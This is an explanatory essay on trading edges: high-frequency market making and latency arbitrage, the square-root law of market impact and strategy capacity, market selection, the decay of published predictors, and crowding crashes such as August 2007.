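High-frequency trading firms have much shorter horizons than Medallion. Their systems trade within fractions of a second, and many of them hold little or nothing overnight. Much of their business is market making, which means standing ready to buy and sell at any moment and living on the small difference between the two prices. With invented numbers:

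1. A firm offers to buy 100 shares at $50.00 each and to sell 100 at $50.01.
2. A pension fund wants to sell, and takes the $50.00. The firm now owns 100 shares.
3. Half a second later somebody else buys them at $50.01. The firm has made 1 dollar on a 5,000-dollar position, or 2 basis points.
4. If instead bad news arrives during that half second, and the price drops to $49.97, the firm has lost 3 dollars.

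One loss like this cancels three gains, so a market maker needs to forecast whether the price is about to move and change its offers before someone better informed takes them. The forecast only has to cover the time it takes to find a buyer, and it doesn't require an opinion about the company.

Virtu Financial, one of the largest such firms, applied to sell shares to the public in 2014. In its registration statement, it reported one losing day in 1,238 trading days, from the start of 2009 to the end of 2013. Virtu executives have said that only about 51 or 52% of the firm's trades make money.

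The two claims are consistent. If each trade were an independent even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, about 25,000 trades a day would be enough to limit losses to one day in 1,238. Virtu makes far more trades than that, so many of them must rise and fall together, or losing days would have been even rarer.

Virtu's record of profitable days is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the firm counted a day as profitable if its trading income exceeded direct costs such as exchange and brokerage fees, without subtracting salaries or the cost of its computers. Its profits were also steady but comparatively small. Virtu's net income in 2013 was about $182 million, while Medallion made nearly $9 billion before fees.

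Other fast traders earn similarly tiny amounts per trade. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) used regulatory data that identified who made each trade in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. In August 2010, fast traders made an average of $1.92 per contract when trading with large institutions and $3.49 when trading with small investors. A contract was worth about $55,000, so they gained around 0.35 and 0.6 basis points. The most aggressive firms, which mostly accepted other traders' offers instead of posting their own, each earned an average of about $45,000 a day.

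A few firms took most of the profits, while new entrants earned less and were more likely to give up. Researchers have described the business as close to winner-takes-all. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, a study of Swedish shares between 2010 and 2014. They found that a firm's reaction speed relative to its rivals accounted for much of the difference in earnings. When a firm moved up the speed ranking by buying a faster connection to the exchange, its results improved. This is stronger evidence that speed raises profits than a simple correlation between the two, which could also arise because rich firms can afford better equipment.

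### Racing for old prices

Speed matters most in latency arbitrage, where a trader profits from a price that is already out of date. Consider a futures contract on an American share index, traded in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New Jersey:

1. The price in Chicago jumps.
2. For a few thousandths of a second the fund is still on sale in New Jersey at the old price, because the news has to travel some 1,200 kilometres.
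3. Several firms see the jump and send orders to buy the fund. The market maker who posted the old price sends a message to withdraw it.
4. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message comes first, that buyer gets the bargain. If the market maker's does, nobody gets it.

Every firm in the race makes the same forecast, that the fund's price is about to rise, and it is nearly always right. Only the firm whose order arrives first makes money from it, so this kind of edge depends little on better judgement.

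Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. These messages included failed attempts, which show who lost each race. Ordinary market data record only successful trades and visible offers. They counted a race whenever several firms tried to take or withdraw the same offer almost simultaneously and at least one failed.

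A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The average race lasted 79 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about a fifth of all trading in those shares. Six firms accounted for over 80% of both the wins and the losses.

The average race was worth only about £2, which adds up to roughly £60 million a year for British shares. The researchers extrapolated from this to estimate around $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide, assuming other exchanges resemble London's. If that is about right, the winners of these races in shares worldwide together made less in a year than Medallion's trading profit in a single year, even before they paid for their cables and radio towers. A speed advantage of microseconds therefore seems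 to be worth much less than a slight edge in forecasting prices a week ahead.

### What the largest firms earn

The biggest trading firms combine fast market making with slower trades. Jane Street, a private New York firm that specialises in exchange-traded funds, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024. It took in about another $24 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg's reports of figures the firm gave its lenders. Its trading revenue of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 exceeded that of every Wall Street bank, and its net income for the quarter was about $6.9 billion. Citadel Securities, which handles a large share of orders from individual American investors, reported net trading revenue of about $9.7 billion for 2024.

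The money Jane Street has made recently exceeds anything in Medallion's history, but it is hard to say how much of it came from short-horizon forecasts. Market makers also earn money for being willing to trade when others want to. Jane Street holds some positions for much longer, and it has owned a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which rises in value for reasons unrelated to trading speed.

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India temporarily barred Jane Street from the country's markets and ordered it to hand over about $570 million. The regulator accused it of buying large quantities of bank shares to push up an index, while holding much bigger bets in options that would pay when the index fell back. Jane Street denies manipulation and calls the trades ordinary arbitrage. If the regulator is right, some of Jane Street's profits came from moving prices and had little to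 do with forecasting.

### Luck, and the firms nobody remembers

With thousands of funds in existence, a few will have excellent records by luck. Medallion's 31 profitable years in a row are weaker evidence against luck than they look. Most funds own assets that tend to rise, so their chance of making money in a given year is better than even. A fund with a 75% chance each year would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of making money 31 years in a row, compared with about 1 in 2 billion for a fund with an even chance. Among 20,000 funds with a 75% chance, two or three would have a perfect record without any special skill.

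The size of Medallion's returns is much harder to attribute to luck. The returns varied enough from year to year that their 31-year average is uncertain by about 6 percentage points, but that average was more than 50 points above the average for American shares. Even allowing for some error in Zuckerman's figures, no plausible number of unskilled funds would produce a gap that large.

A fund can also look brilliant for decades by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong. For example, it might collect premiums for insuring others against market crashes, then lose everything in the first real crash. Medallion instead had two of its best years in 2000 and 2008, when share prices fell heavily, with gross returns of 128% and 152%. Cornell found that its returns tended to be higher when the market's were lower, so they weren't a reward for bearing ordinary market risk. The fund did face a danger that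 the yearly returns don't show. In August 2007 it lost about a fifth of its value within days, when many quantitative funds sold similar positions at once, though it still finished the year up 137% before fees.

Skill explains the results of Medallion and Virtu much better than luck does. Survivorship bias is a more serious problem when estimating what a new forecaster with a small edge should expect. People study Renaissance because it succeeded, and they don't write books about firms that hired good mathematicians, found a small edge and lost it after two years.

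In 2012 Knight Capital was one of the largest market makers in American shares, but whatever edge its forecasts had did not protect it from an error in its own software. On the morning of 1 August it installed new trading software incorrectly, and within 45 minutes its system had made about 4 million unintended trades and lost more than $460 million. Investors had to rescue Knight within days, and a rival, Getco, merged with it the following year. Virtu bought the combined company in 2017.

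Nobody knows what fraction of the firms that tried to profit from short-horizon edges got rich, because nobody has a full list of them. In the E-mini study, the typical newcomer did worse than the established firms and often left. These newcomers already had the money and equipment to compete, so the success rate among everyone who thought they had an edge is presumably lower still.

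## Why does an edge earn less as the capital behind it grows?

Buying a share pushes its price up, and buying more pushes it up further. A trader who doubles an order therefore pays a higher average price, whereas the bettor in Kelly's model can double the stake at the same odds. *Order flow and price formation* (Lillo, 2021) describes this market impact as the main cost of trading for medium and large investors. Market impact is also the main reason a strategy that works well with $1 million may earn almost nothing extra on its tenth billion.

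### How a large order moves the price

At any moment, only a few shares are for sale at the best price. On the most heavily traded Tokyo shares they amount to about a ten-thousandth of the day's volume, as Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, report. Suppose a trader wants $5 million of a share that trades $1 billion a day:

1. The order is only 0.5% of the day's volume, but it is about 50 times what is on offer at the best price. Buying everything at once would mean paying much worse prices.
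2. The trader's software splits the order into pieces and waits a minute or two between them, so that new sellers can turn up. In Tokyo, an order of this relative size typically goes through in about ten pieces.
3. Each purchase pushes the price up slightly. Part of the push fades before the next purchase, but the rest accumulates.
4. The last piece therefore costs more than the first, and the average price paid is higher than the price at the start.

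The square-root law gives the average size of the whole push:

impact = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

An order moves the price by *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*), where *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the day's trading volume, *σ* is the daily volatility, and *Y* is a constant, usually between about 0.5 and 1. With a volatility of 2% and *Y* = 0.7, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.7 × 2% × 0.1, or 14 basis points. Bouchaud (2022) points out in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* that, because of the square root, such an order has ten times the impact that a proportional rule would suggest.

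Quadrupling the order doubles the impact, and the trader pays that higher impact on four times as many shares. The cost in dollars is therefore eight times as large, while the expected gain from the forecast is only four times as large. If the order keeps growing, the cost eventually exceeds the gain.

Trading more slowly doesn't seem to reduce an order's price impact much. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of market volume while it runs and the other 1%. The first takes ten times as long but moves the price by essentially the same amount. However, in the model in *The two square root laws of market impact* (Durin, Rosenbaum and Szymanski, 2023), faster orders of the same size move the price more. Either way, a short-horizon forecaster has little time to spread out an order.

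### How good the evidence is

Most early studies of price impact each relied on a single firm's private trading records. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that distinguished traders. They treated consecutive purchases (or sales) by the same trader as pieces of one large order, and measured how price impact grew with order size.

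Under the law, impact grows with size to the power 0.5. Across 2,299 measurements, one for each actively traded share before and after a 2015 system upgrade, the average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that obeyed the law exactly, they got the same average and almost the same spread, so most of the variation between shares is probably sampling noise. Across 1,293 individual traders, the average exponent was 0.493, though the estimates varied more. *Y* averaged 0.84 across the shares.

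Results from other markets are similar. Capital Fund Management (CFM), a hedge fund in Paris, has studied its own futures trades twice:

- Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*, found exponents of 0.5 to 0.6 in nearly 500,000 trades from 2007 to 2010.
- Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, found 0.48 in about 190,000 large orders from 2012 to 2022.

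CFM's researchers have written much of the literature on the law, but researchers elsewhere have found much the same. *Market Impact* (Said, 2022) lists nine studies of shares, futures, options and Bitcoin, only some of them by CFM, with exponents between 0.4 and 0.6.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) adds a little evidence from Apple shares. It used 178 days of public Nasdaq data, which don't identify the traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged together to reconstruct 1,012 large orders from the first 20 days. The estimated exponent was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. That interval rules out proportional impact but is too wide to confirm the square root. The estimate of *Y* was 0.69, but Vasaikar thinks the true value could be as low as half that because the method mixes in other people's trades.

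The law holds for orders between roughly 0.05% and about 10% of the day's volume. For smaller orders, impact is closer to proportional to size. Lillo also reports that a logarithmic curve fits one large set of American orders better than a square root does. Investors rarely trade more than a tenth of the day's volume, so there is too little data to say with much confidence what it would cost to buy half of it.

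### Information or mechanics

Economists have traditionally explained price impact by information. People buy when they have reason to expect a rise, so the price might have risen without them, and others who notice the buying raise their own prices. The rival, mechanical explanation is that any purchase, even an uninformed one, uses up the lowest-priced offers, so the price has to rise to reach more sellers.

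Tóth and colleagues derive the square root from a version of the mechanical explanation. Few people are waiting to sell very close to the current price, because those who were have already sold. The number of shares for sale at each price grows in proportion to its distance above the current price. If it grows at a rate *b*, a price rise of *Δ* reaches a total of *bΔ*²/2 shares. To buy *Q* shares, the trader must therefore push the price up by √(2*Q*/*b*).

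The evidence currently favours a mechanical explanation of price impact. Maitrier and colleagues shuffled the traders' identities in the Tokyo records, so that each supposed large order was a mixture of unrelated trades, and got the same impact curve. Bouchaud reports that CFM placed random trades in 2010 and 2011, and that their short-term impact was indistinguishable from that of its ordinary trades.

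Researchers still dispute the exact mechanism. Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives the law from the fact that past price changes barely help predict future ones. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this argument works only if market participants can tell which anonymous trades came from the same trader. The argument would also imply that an isolated order doesn't follow the law, which doesn't seem to match their data.

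If the mechanical explanation is right, better forecasts don't reduce a trader's price impact. A trader who knew tomorrow's price for certain would move today's price as much as one who bought the same amount on a coin toss.

Lillo reports that the price impact of buying fades to about two thirds of its peak by the end of the day and perhaps one third after 50 days, although by then other price movements make it hard to measure. A trader therefore can't count on selling at the price that the buying created.

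### The best size for an order

We can use the square-root law to estimate how much money can usefully be traded on a forecast. The figures below come from a rough calculation with invented inputs.

Suppose a forecaster expects a share to rise by a fraction *a* of its price. Impact builds up from zero during the order, and under the square-root law its average is two thirds of its final value, as Said notes. The expected profit is the forecast gain minus that cost:

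profit = *aQ* − ⅔ × *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*) × *Q*

The next dollar of shares is worth buying as long as the expected gain exceeds the impact so far, so the trader should stop when impact equals *a*. That happens at:

*Q* = *V* × (*a*/*Yσ*)²

At that size, impact takes two thirds of the gross gain, leaving a profit of *aQ*/3. Hey and colleagues get the same two-thirds share in a more detailed model in which impact fades. Like Durin and colleagues, they also find that the best order size grows with the square of the forecast gain.

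Take an edge of 10 basis points, a volatility of 2%, *Y* = 0.7 and a daily volume of $1 billion. The best order is about $5.1 million, and its expected profit is about $1,700. Other sizes do worse:

| Order size | Final impact (basis points) | Expected profit | Profit per dollar bought (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | 5 | $850 | 6.7 |
| $2.6 million | 7 | $1,350 | 5.3 |
| $5.1 million | 10 | $1,700 | 3.3 |
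| $10.2 million | 14 | $580 | 0.6 |
| $15.3 million | 17 | −$2,370 | −1.5 |

A trade a quarter of the best size earns half of the maximum profit. A trade twice the best size earns about a third of the maximum, and above $11.5 million the trader loses money even though the forecast is correct on average.

These figures include only the cost of buying. If the price rise caused by the purchase has faded by the time the trader sells, selling costs as much as buying did. The most profitable order then shrinks to a quarter of its earlier size, about $1.3 million, and the profit falls to about $425.

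Kelly's rule limits the stake in proportion to the bettor's wealth, while price impact limits it in proportion to the market's volume. For a one-day bet like the one in the table, Kelly's rule (ignoring impact) gives a position of about 2.5 times the trader's wealth, which is the edge divided by the variance (0.001 ÷ 0.0004). A trader with $100,000 would reach the Kelly limit long before impact mattered. A trader with more than about $2 million would reach the $5.1 million impact limit first, and more wealth would not increase what this forecast can earn.

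A fund can spread its money over many shares. If it finds 1,000 such opportunities every day, pays for price impact when it opens and closes each position, and trades 250 days a year, its best possible profit is about $106 million a year, on positions of about $1.3 billion. With $250 million of its own capital and leverage of about five to one, the fund earns 42% a year before fees and interest. With $1 billion of capital it earns 11%, and with $10 billion about 1%, because the profit is $106 million in every case. The real maximum profit would be lower because buying one share also pushes up the prices of related shares, by roughly a fifth as much according to studies that Lillo reviews.

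Capacity is finite only because the impact cost per dollar traded rises with size. According to *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014), capacity would be unlimited if all costs were proportional to the amount traded, as a broker's commission is, because every extra dollar would earn the same as the last.

Traders also have to estimate impact, and underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it. Vasaikar's two values for Apple differ by a factor of two. If *Y* is really 0.7 but the trader in the table believes it is 0.35, the trader will place an order four times the best size and lose about $6,800 on average. If the values are reversed, the order will be a quarter of the best size and still earn half of the available profit. Hey and colleagues find a similar pattern when traders misjudge the shape of the impact curve or how quickly impact fades. Errors that make them trade too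 cautiously reduce profits, while errors that make them trade too aggressively can turn profits into losses.

### What a better forecast is worth

A larger edge earns more on each dollar and also justifies a larger order. Substituting the best order size into the profit formula, and counting only the cost of buying, gives:

profit = *V* × *a*³ / (3*Y*²*σ*²)

Profit rises with the cube of the edge, so a forecaster with twice the edge can earn eight times as much from the same market. Small fixed costs therefore reduce profit sharply. A commission of 2 basis points that cuts an edge from 10 basis points to 8 lowers profit by about half.

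This matters for any claim about a much better forecaster, human or machine, because Medallion's limit of about $10 billion reflects the size of its own edge, not a limit on forecasting in general. But the cube rule is reliable only where the square-root law is. In the example, an edge of 44 basis points would justify an order of $100 million, a tenth of the day's volume, with an expected profit of about $148,000, or 87 times as much as before. An edge of 100 basis points would justify an order of about half the day's volume, where there is hardly any evidence about costs. With these inputs, an edge below about 3 basis points would justify only orders so small that impact is roughly proportional to size, and profit then rises with the square of the edge instead of the cube.

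Capacity is also lower at very short horizons. Suppose two forecasters are equally skilled, meaning that their forecasts have the same correlation with the outcomes, but one looks a day ahead and the other five minutes. A trading day of six and a half hours contains 78 five-minute periods, and prices typically move about a ninth as much in five minutes as in a day (the square root of 78 is about nine). The short-horizon forecaster's expected gain per dollar traded is therefore about nine times smaller, the best order is 78 times smaller, and the profit per order is about 690 times smaller. The short-horizon forecaster can place 78 times as many orders, but still earns only about a ninth of the other's total profit. Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes that the impact of each order has gone before the next one starts.

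The five-minute forecaster needs a correlation about twice as high to earn as much as the one-day forecaster. It may achieve this, because prices could well be easier to predict a few minutes ahead. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* reaches the same general conclusion, that capacity rises as turnover falls.

### Growth with a ceiling and without one

The difference between capped and uncapped growth soon becomes enormous. Suppose a fund starts with $10 billion and earns 66.1% a year, Medallion's average gross return. If it could reinvest everything at that rate, it would have more wealth than all the world's households combined within 22 years. The *Global Wealth Report 2023*, from Credit Suisse and UBS, estimates world household wealth at about $454 trillion at the end of 2022. Doubling that figure would add less than a year and a half.

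Now suppose instead that $10 billion is the most the strategy can use. The fund then earns $6.6 billion every year and pays it out:

| Years | Everything reinvested at 66.1% | Capped, payouts kept as cash | Capped, payouts invested elsewhere at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $126 billion | $43 billion | $48 billion |
| 10 | $1.6 trillion | $76 billion | $101 billion |
| 15 | $20 trillion | $109 billion | $176 billion |
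| 22 | $705 trillion | $155 billion | $334 billion |

The owners in the last column are still very rich, but over time their wealth grows at closer to 7% a year, a rate that other people can earn without forecasting skill. After 22 years, the 7% investments bring in over $20 billion a year, about three times as much as the strategy.

The ceiling can rise as the market grows. In the formula above, profit is proportional to market volume, so a market that trades 5% more each year lets the fund earn 5% more. New markets add their own capacity. Better forecasts can raise the ceiling a lot, but to keep growing at 66% a year through better forecasts alone, a fund at its ceiling would have to increase its edge by about 18% every year (the cube root of 1.66 is about 1.18). The edge would be 2.3 times as large after five years and 5.4 times as large after ten. With the inputs used here, a fund that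 began with an edge of 10 basis points would be placing orders larger than a tenth of the day's volume before the end of the ninth year.

### Who gets the money when skill has a limit

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models what happens to returns when good managers can use only so much capital. In the model, nobody knows a manager's skill for certain and everyone learns about it from past returns, so investors put money into funds that have done well. The extra money makes those funds harder to run profitably, and it keeps arriving until investors expect no better return, after fees, than they could get from an index fund.

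Suppose a manager could beat the index by 5% a year on a very small sum, and every $100 million in the fund lowers this by one percentage point. If the manager charges a 1% fee, investors add money until the fund reaches $400 million. The manager then beats the index by 1% before fees and collects $4 million a year, while the investors only match the index. A better manager who starts at 9% ends up with $800 million and collects $8 million a year, but the investors in that fund also only match the index.

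So ordinary returns after fees don't prove that a manager lacks skill. In this model, skill shows up in the fund's size and the manager's income. Medallion avoided ordinary returns by refusing outside money, which limited the fund's size and kept its profits with the people who produced them. The owner of a superior advisor would have the same reason to keep it private.

In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015) tested whether American stock funds earn lower returns as they grow. Comparing large and small funds is misleading because skilled managers tend to attract more money, which can hide the harm that size does. Following one fund over time creates a different bias, because a good year makes the fund larger afterwards. Using methods that avoid these biases, they estimated that a fund's returns fall as it grows, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish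 from zero.

That result is weak support for Berk and Green, but we can infer little from it about fast trading. Most share funds trade slowly and hold large, heavily traded companies, so price impact should hurt them less than it would hurt a fund that replaces its positions every week.

They found much stronger evidence that a fund's returns fall as the whole industry of actively managed funds grows. Managers appeared to become more skilled over the years, but their returns didn't improve, because they were competing with more money run by other skilled managers.

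## Can rivals wear an edge away, or does the best forecaster end up owning the market?

Good forecasters win money from worse ones, so their share of the total should grow with every round of trading. If this went on long enough, the best forecaster would own everything, and prices would reflect only that forecaster's beliefs. Economists call this idea the market selection hypothesis.

The idea that the best forecaster ends up owning the market borrows from natural selection. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that profitable firms survive whether their owners planned well or were merely lucky. Economists often credit Milton Friedman with the version about financial markets. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) also credits him, and treats the argument as a foundation of the theory that nobody can reliably beat the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The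 Market Organism*, call it an old Chicago School argument and think crediting Friedman is a mistake.

### Two bettors and one pot

Blume and Easley illustrate selection with a simple economy that works like a betting pool. In each round either A or B happens. To use invented numbers, the true chance of A is 0.60, which one bettor believes, while the other believes it is 0.55. Each bettor divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, as Kelly's rule recommends when nobody takes a cut. They then split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the outcome that happened.

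Suppose they start with $100 each. The accurate bettor puts $60 on A and $40 on B, and the other puts $55 and $45. If A happens, the accurate bettor ends up with $104.35 and the other with $95.65. If B happens, they have $94.12 and $105.88. The ratio of their wealth is therefore multiplied by 60/55 after A and by 40/45 after B, and its logarithm changes on average by:

0.6 × ln(60/55) + 0.4 × ln(40/45) ≈ 0.0051 per round

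This quantity is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a belief is from the truth. At 0.0051 per round, the ratio doubles every 136 rounds. Because of luck, the accurate bettor still has only about a 71% chance of being ahead after the first 136 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the accurate bettor typically has 163 times as much money as the other, or 99.4% of the total, and has about a 94% chance of being ahead.

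But the accurate bettor's edge shrinks as their share of the money grows. In this model, the price of a bet on A is the average of the two bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. While the accurate bettor has very little money, a bet that pays $1 if A happens costs about 55 cents and is worth 60, an edge of 9%. Once they have half the money, the price is 57.5 cents and the edge is 4.3%. At 90% of the money, the edge is 0.8% and their wealth grows at about a hundredth of its original rate. They end up with the whole $200 pot and can win no more, because the other bettor has nothing left.

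### What decides who survives

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that selection works much more generally, and Alvaro Sandroni had published related results in 2000. They assume complete markets, in which people can bet separately on every possible outcome. Only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs then decide who keeps any wealth in the long run. In the betting pool, each trader has a survival index:

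survival index = ln(share of wealth kept each round) − relative entropy

The trader with the highest index ends up with everything. If all traders are equally patient, that is the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth.

Small differences in saving can reverse the result. If the accurate bettor spends 1% of their wealth each round and the other spends 0.4%, their indices are −0.0101 and −0.0091, so the less accurate bettor wins and the price settles at the wrong value, 0.55. Withdrawing profits has the same effect as spending them, so Medallion, which pays out whatever it earns above its size limit, can't take over its markets this way, however good its forecasts are.

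The winner can also be wrong. Suppose the true chance is still 0.60 but the bettors believe 0.55 and 0.66. When they have equal wealth, the price is 0.605, almost correct. But the bettor who believes 0.55 is slightly closer to the truth in relative entropy and gradually takes all the money, which moves the price away from the truth and toward 0.55. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* raises this as a general problem with the standard models, because opposite errors can no longer cancel out once only the most accurate trader is left.

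Other assumptions matter as well:

- The theorem needs an economy that doesn't grow too fast. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) confirms the hypothesis to a large extent but finds that, in a growing economy, willingness to take risks also helps people survive.
- In incomplete markets, Blume and Easley show, the hypothesis fails. Someone who wrongly expects high returns may save more because of it and outgrow a realist who has no way to bet against the mistake.
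- In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, whether less rational traders survive depends partly on how the costs they face compare with those of their rivals.

Even where selection works, it can be extremely slow. Suppose an investor overestimates the yearly return on shares by two percentage points, and the volatility of shares is 20%. If that investor and an accurate rival both follow Kelly's rule, the rival gains on them at a rate of 0.02² ÷ (2 × 0.20²), or 0.005 a year. At that rate, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the investor's doubles about every 139 years. The rate in the betting pool was nearly the same, but per round instead of per year. In work published in 2008, the economist Hongjun Yan also concluded that selection is very slow.

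Short horizons remove this obstacle, since a trader who settles 100 independent bets a day reaches 136 on the second day. Selection should therefore be fastest in the kind of trading that Renaissance and Virtu do. But that trading can also absorb the least capital, so if one firm won all the money in it, most of the world's wealth would still belong to other people.

### Rivals who learn

The bettor who believes 0.55 never changes their mind, however often A happens. Suppose the rival instead starts by treating every chance of A from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule after each round. This rival loses heavily at first, but after 1,000 rounds the accurate bettor is typically only about 20 times richer than this rival, compared with 163 times richer than the bettor who never updates. After 10,000 rounds, the accurate bettor is about 65 times richer than the rival who updates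 and more than 10 billion trillion times richer than the one who doesn't.

Against the learner, the accurate bettor's lead grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling the lead takes four times as many rounds. The accurate bettor still wins in the end, which fits Blume and Easley's finding that the market favours learners who have less left to learn. But the lead no longer grows exponentially, and a rival who can also copy the accurate bettor's trades would catch up sooner.

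### What happened to published edges

Financial economists have published hundreds of ways to predict which shares will beat others. We know when each one became public, so these methods offer a good test of what happens to an edge once rivals hear about it.

McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 predictors from 80 papers. For most predictors, they bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst, meaning they sold borrowed shares to profit from a fall. These portfolios earned an average of 58.2 basis points a month in the years covered by the original papers. Returns were 26% lower than in those years between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

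The first drop shows roughly how much of the original result was luck, because a pattern that never existed should vanish in new data. McLean and Pontiff regard 26% as an upper limit on this, as some traders read the papers before publication. They attribute the rest of the decline, at least 32 percentage points, to people trading on the research. Trading volume and short selling in the affected shares rose after publication, which supports their explanation. The decline was also larger for predictors that were cheap to trade on, and it seems to have been larger for those that use only past prices and trading data, which quantitative firms rely on heavily.

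*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) argues that the patterns were not mostly luck. They kept 74% of their original return in the first three years after the original data ended, and only about half later on. A drop caused by luck would have appeared as soon as the original data ended, so the later decline must reflect a real change.

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) found that returns fell by 42% overall after the original data ended, and by 71% for predictors that their discoverers had explained by risk. The difference between the two groups is only marginally significant, but there is no sign that the risk-based predictors held up better, as we would expect if their returns were a fair reward for bearing risk. Investors would have no reason to compete such returns away.

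*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examined 72 predictors and found that their Sharpe ratios fell by about half after publication. The fall was about five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This might be because traders now respond more effectively, or because researchers had already found the strongest patterns and were increasingly publishing flukes.

The most recent figures are the bleakest. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, looked at about 200 predictors and separated the effect of time from the effect of company size. These are the median returns in basis points a month, before trading costs:

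| | All American shares | Roughly the 3,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

Since 2006, the predictors' results among larger companies have varied about as much as they would if none of the predictors worked. After adjusting for luck, the best one earned only 6 basis points a month. Chen and Welch don't think the original discoveries were false, and say that investors have mostly "traded away" the returns. Publication is only part of the reason, and cheaper and faster computerised trading also made the patterns easier to exploit.

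When market impact limits the size of a large trader's orders, profit rises with the cube of the edge. If the edge shrank by 58%, the trader would keep only about 7% of the original profit.

All these studies concern public methods, and most of the portfolios change only monthly. Chen and Welch leave open whether private data or machine learning can do better. A secret five-minute signal could last much longer than a published one because nobody has read about it, or fade much sooner because it produces so much data for rivals to learn from. Trading firms don't publish the signals that stopped working, so there is little evidence either way.

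### When several traders have the same forecast

Rivals can also reduce an edge without knowing they share it. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, examined about 7.7 million large institutional orders in American shares between 2007 and 2010. Prices moved in proportion to the square root of the combined order (purchases minus sales), regardless of how many investors had placed it. If four funds each buy the same amount at the same time, the price moves twice as far as it would for one.

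We can extend the earlier example of a 10-basis-point edge in a share that trades $1 billion a day. Suppose several traders have the same forecast and buy at the same time, and each chooses the order that is most profitable given what the others are buying. Counting only the cost of buying, they earn:

| Traders with the same forecast | Combined order | Combined profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
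| 1 | $5.1 million | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| 2 | $7.3 million | $1,470 | $735 |
| 4 | $9.1 million | $1,010 | $250 |
| 10 | $10.4 million | $500 | $50 |

Each trader buys too much because the others bear part of the extra cost, and this lowers their combined profit. Ten users of the same advisor would have this problem even if no outsider ever discovered its method. Exclusive access to the forecast would be worth 34 times as much to a user as sharing it with the other nine.

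### Selling together

Crowding is more dangerous when traders use leverage. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and $500 million of positions, and its lenders cap that ratio at five to one. A 2% fall in the positions costs it $10 million. It now has $90 million of its own and can hold only $450 million of positions, so it has to sell $40 million of its remaining $490 million. If other funds hold the same shares, its selling lowers the value of their positions, and they have to sell too.

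In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative share funds suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, think the losses began when a large fund or a bank's trading desk sold one or more big portfolios very quickly, probably because it had to raise cash or cut risk. The resulting losses put pressure on everyone with similar positions, including Medallion.

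In the published version, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to date the selling more precisely, to a short burst from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, market makers also temporarily withdrew, leaving fewer buyers. Khandani and Lo inferred all this mainly by simulating typical strategies. They present the forced sale as a hypothesis, and nobody has publicly confirmed who sold first.

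Earlier competition may have made the crash worse. *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, LeCompte's summary of the 2007 paper, reports that returns on these strategies declined steadily from 1995 to 2007 as more money came in, and that funds needed about 4.5 times as much leverage by the end. As an edge shrinks, its owners are therefore tempted to borrow more just as more rivals are holding the same positions. Khandani and Lo, quoted in *Short Interest Crowding and Liquidity Crisis*, also blamed a "general lack of awareness" of how crowded the strategies had become.

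Funds now know about the danger of crowded trades but still get caught in them. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* tentatively links a run of losses in June and July 2025 to the unwinding of crowded positions. Advisor Perspectives (2026), citing Goldman Sachs data, reported that computer-driven funds that buy some shares and sell others short lost 3.1% in five days in late June 2026, their worst such stretch since December 2023, and another 2.1% the following week. Goldman attributed the first loss mainly to the unwinding of crowded trades, according to a CNBC report relayed by NPinvestor (2026).

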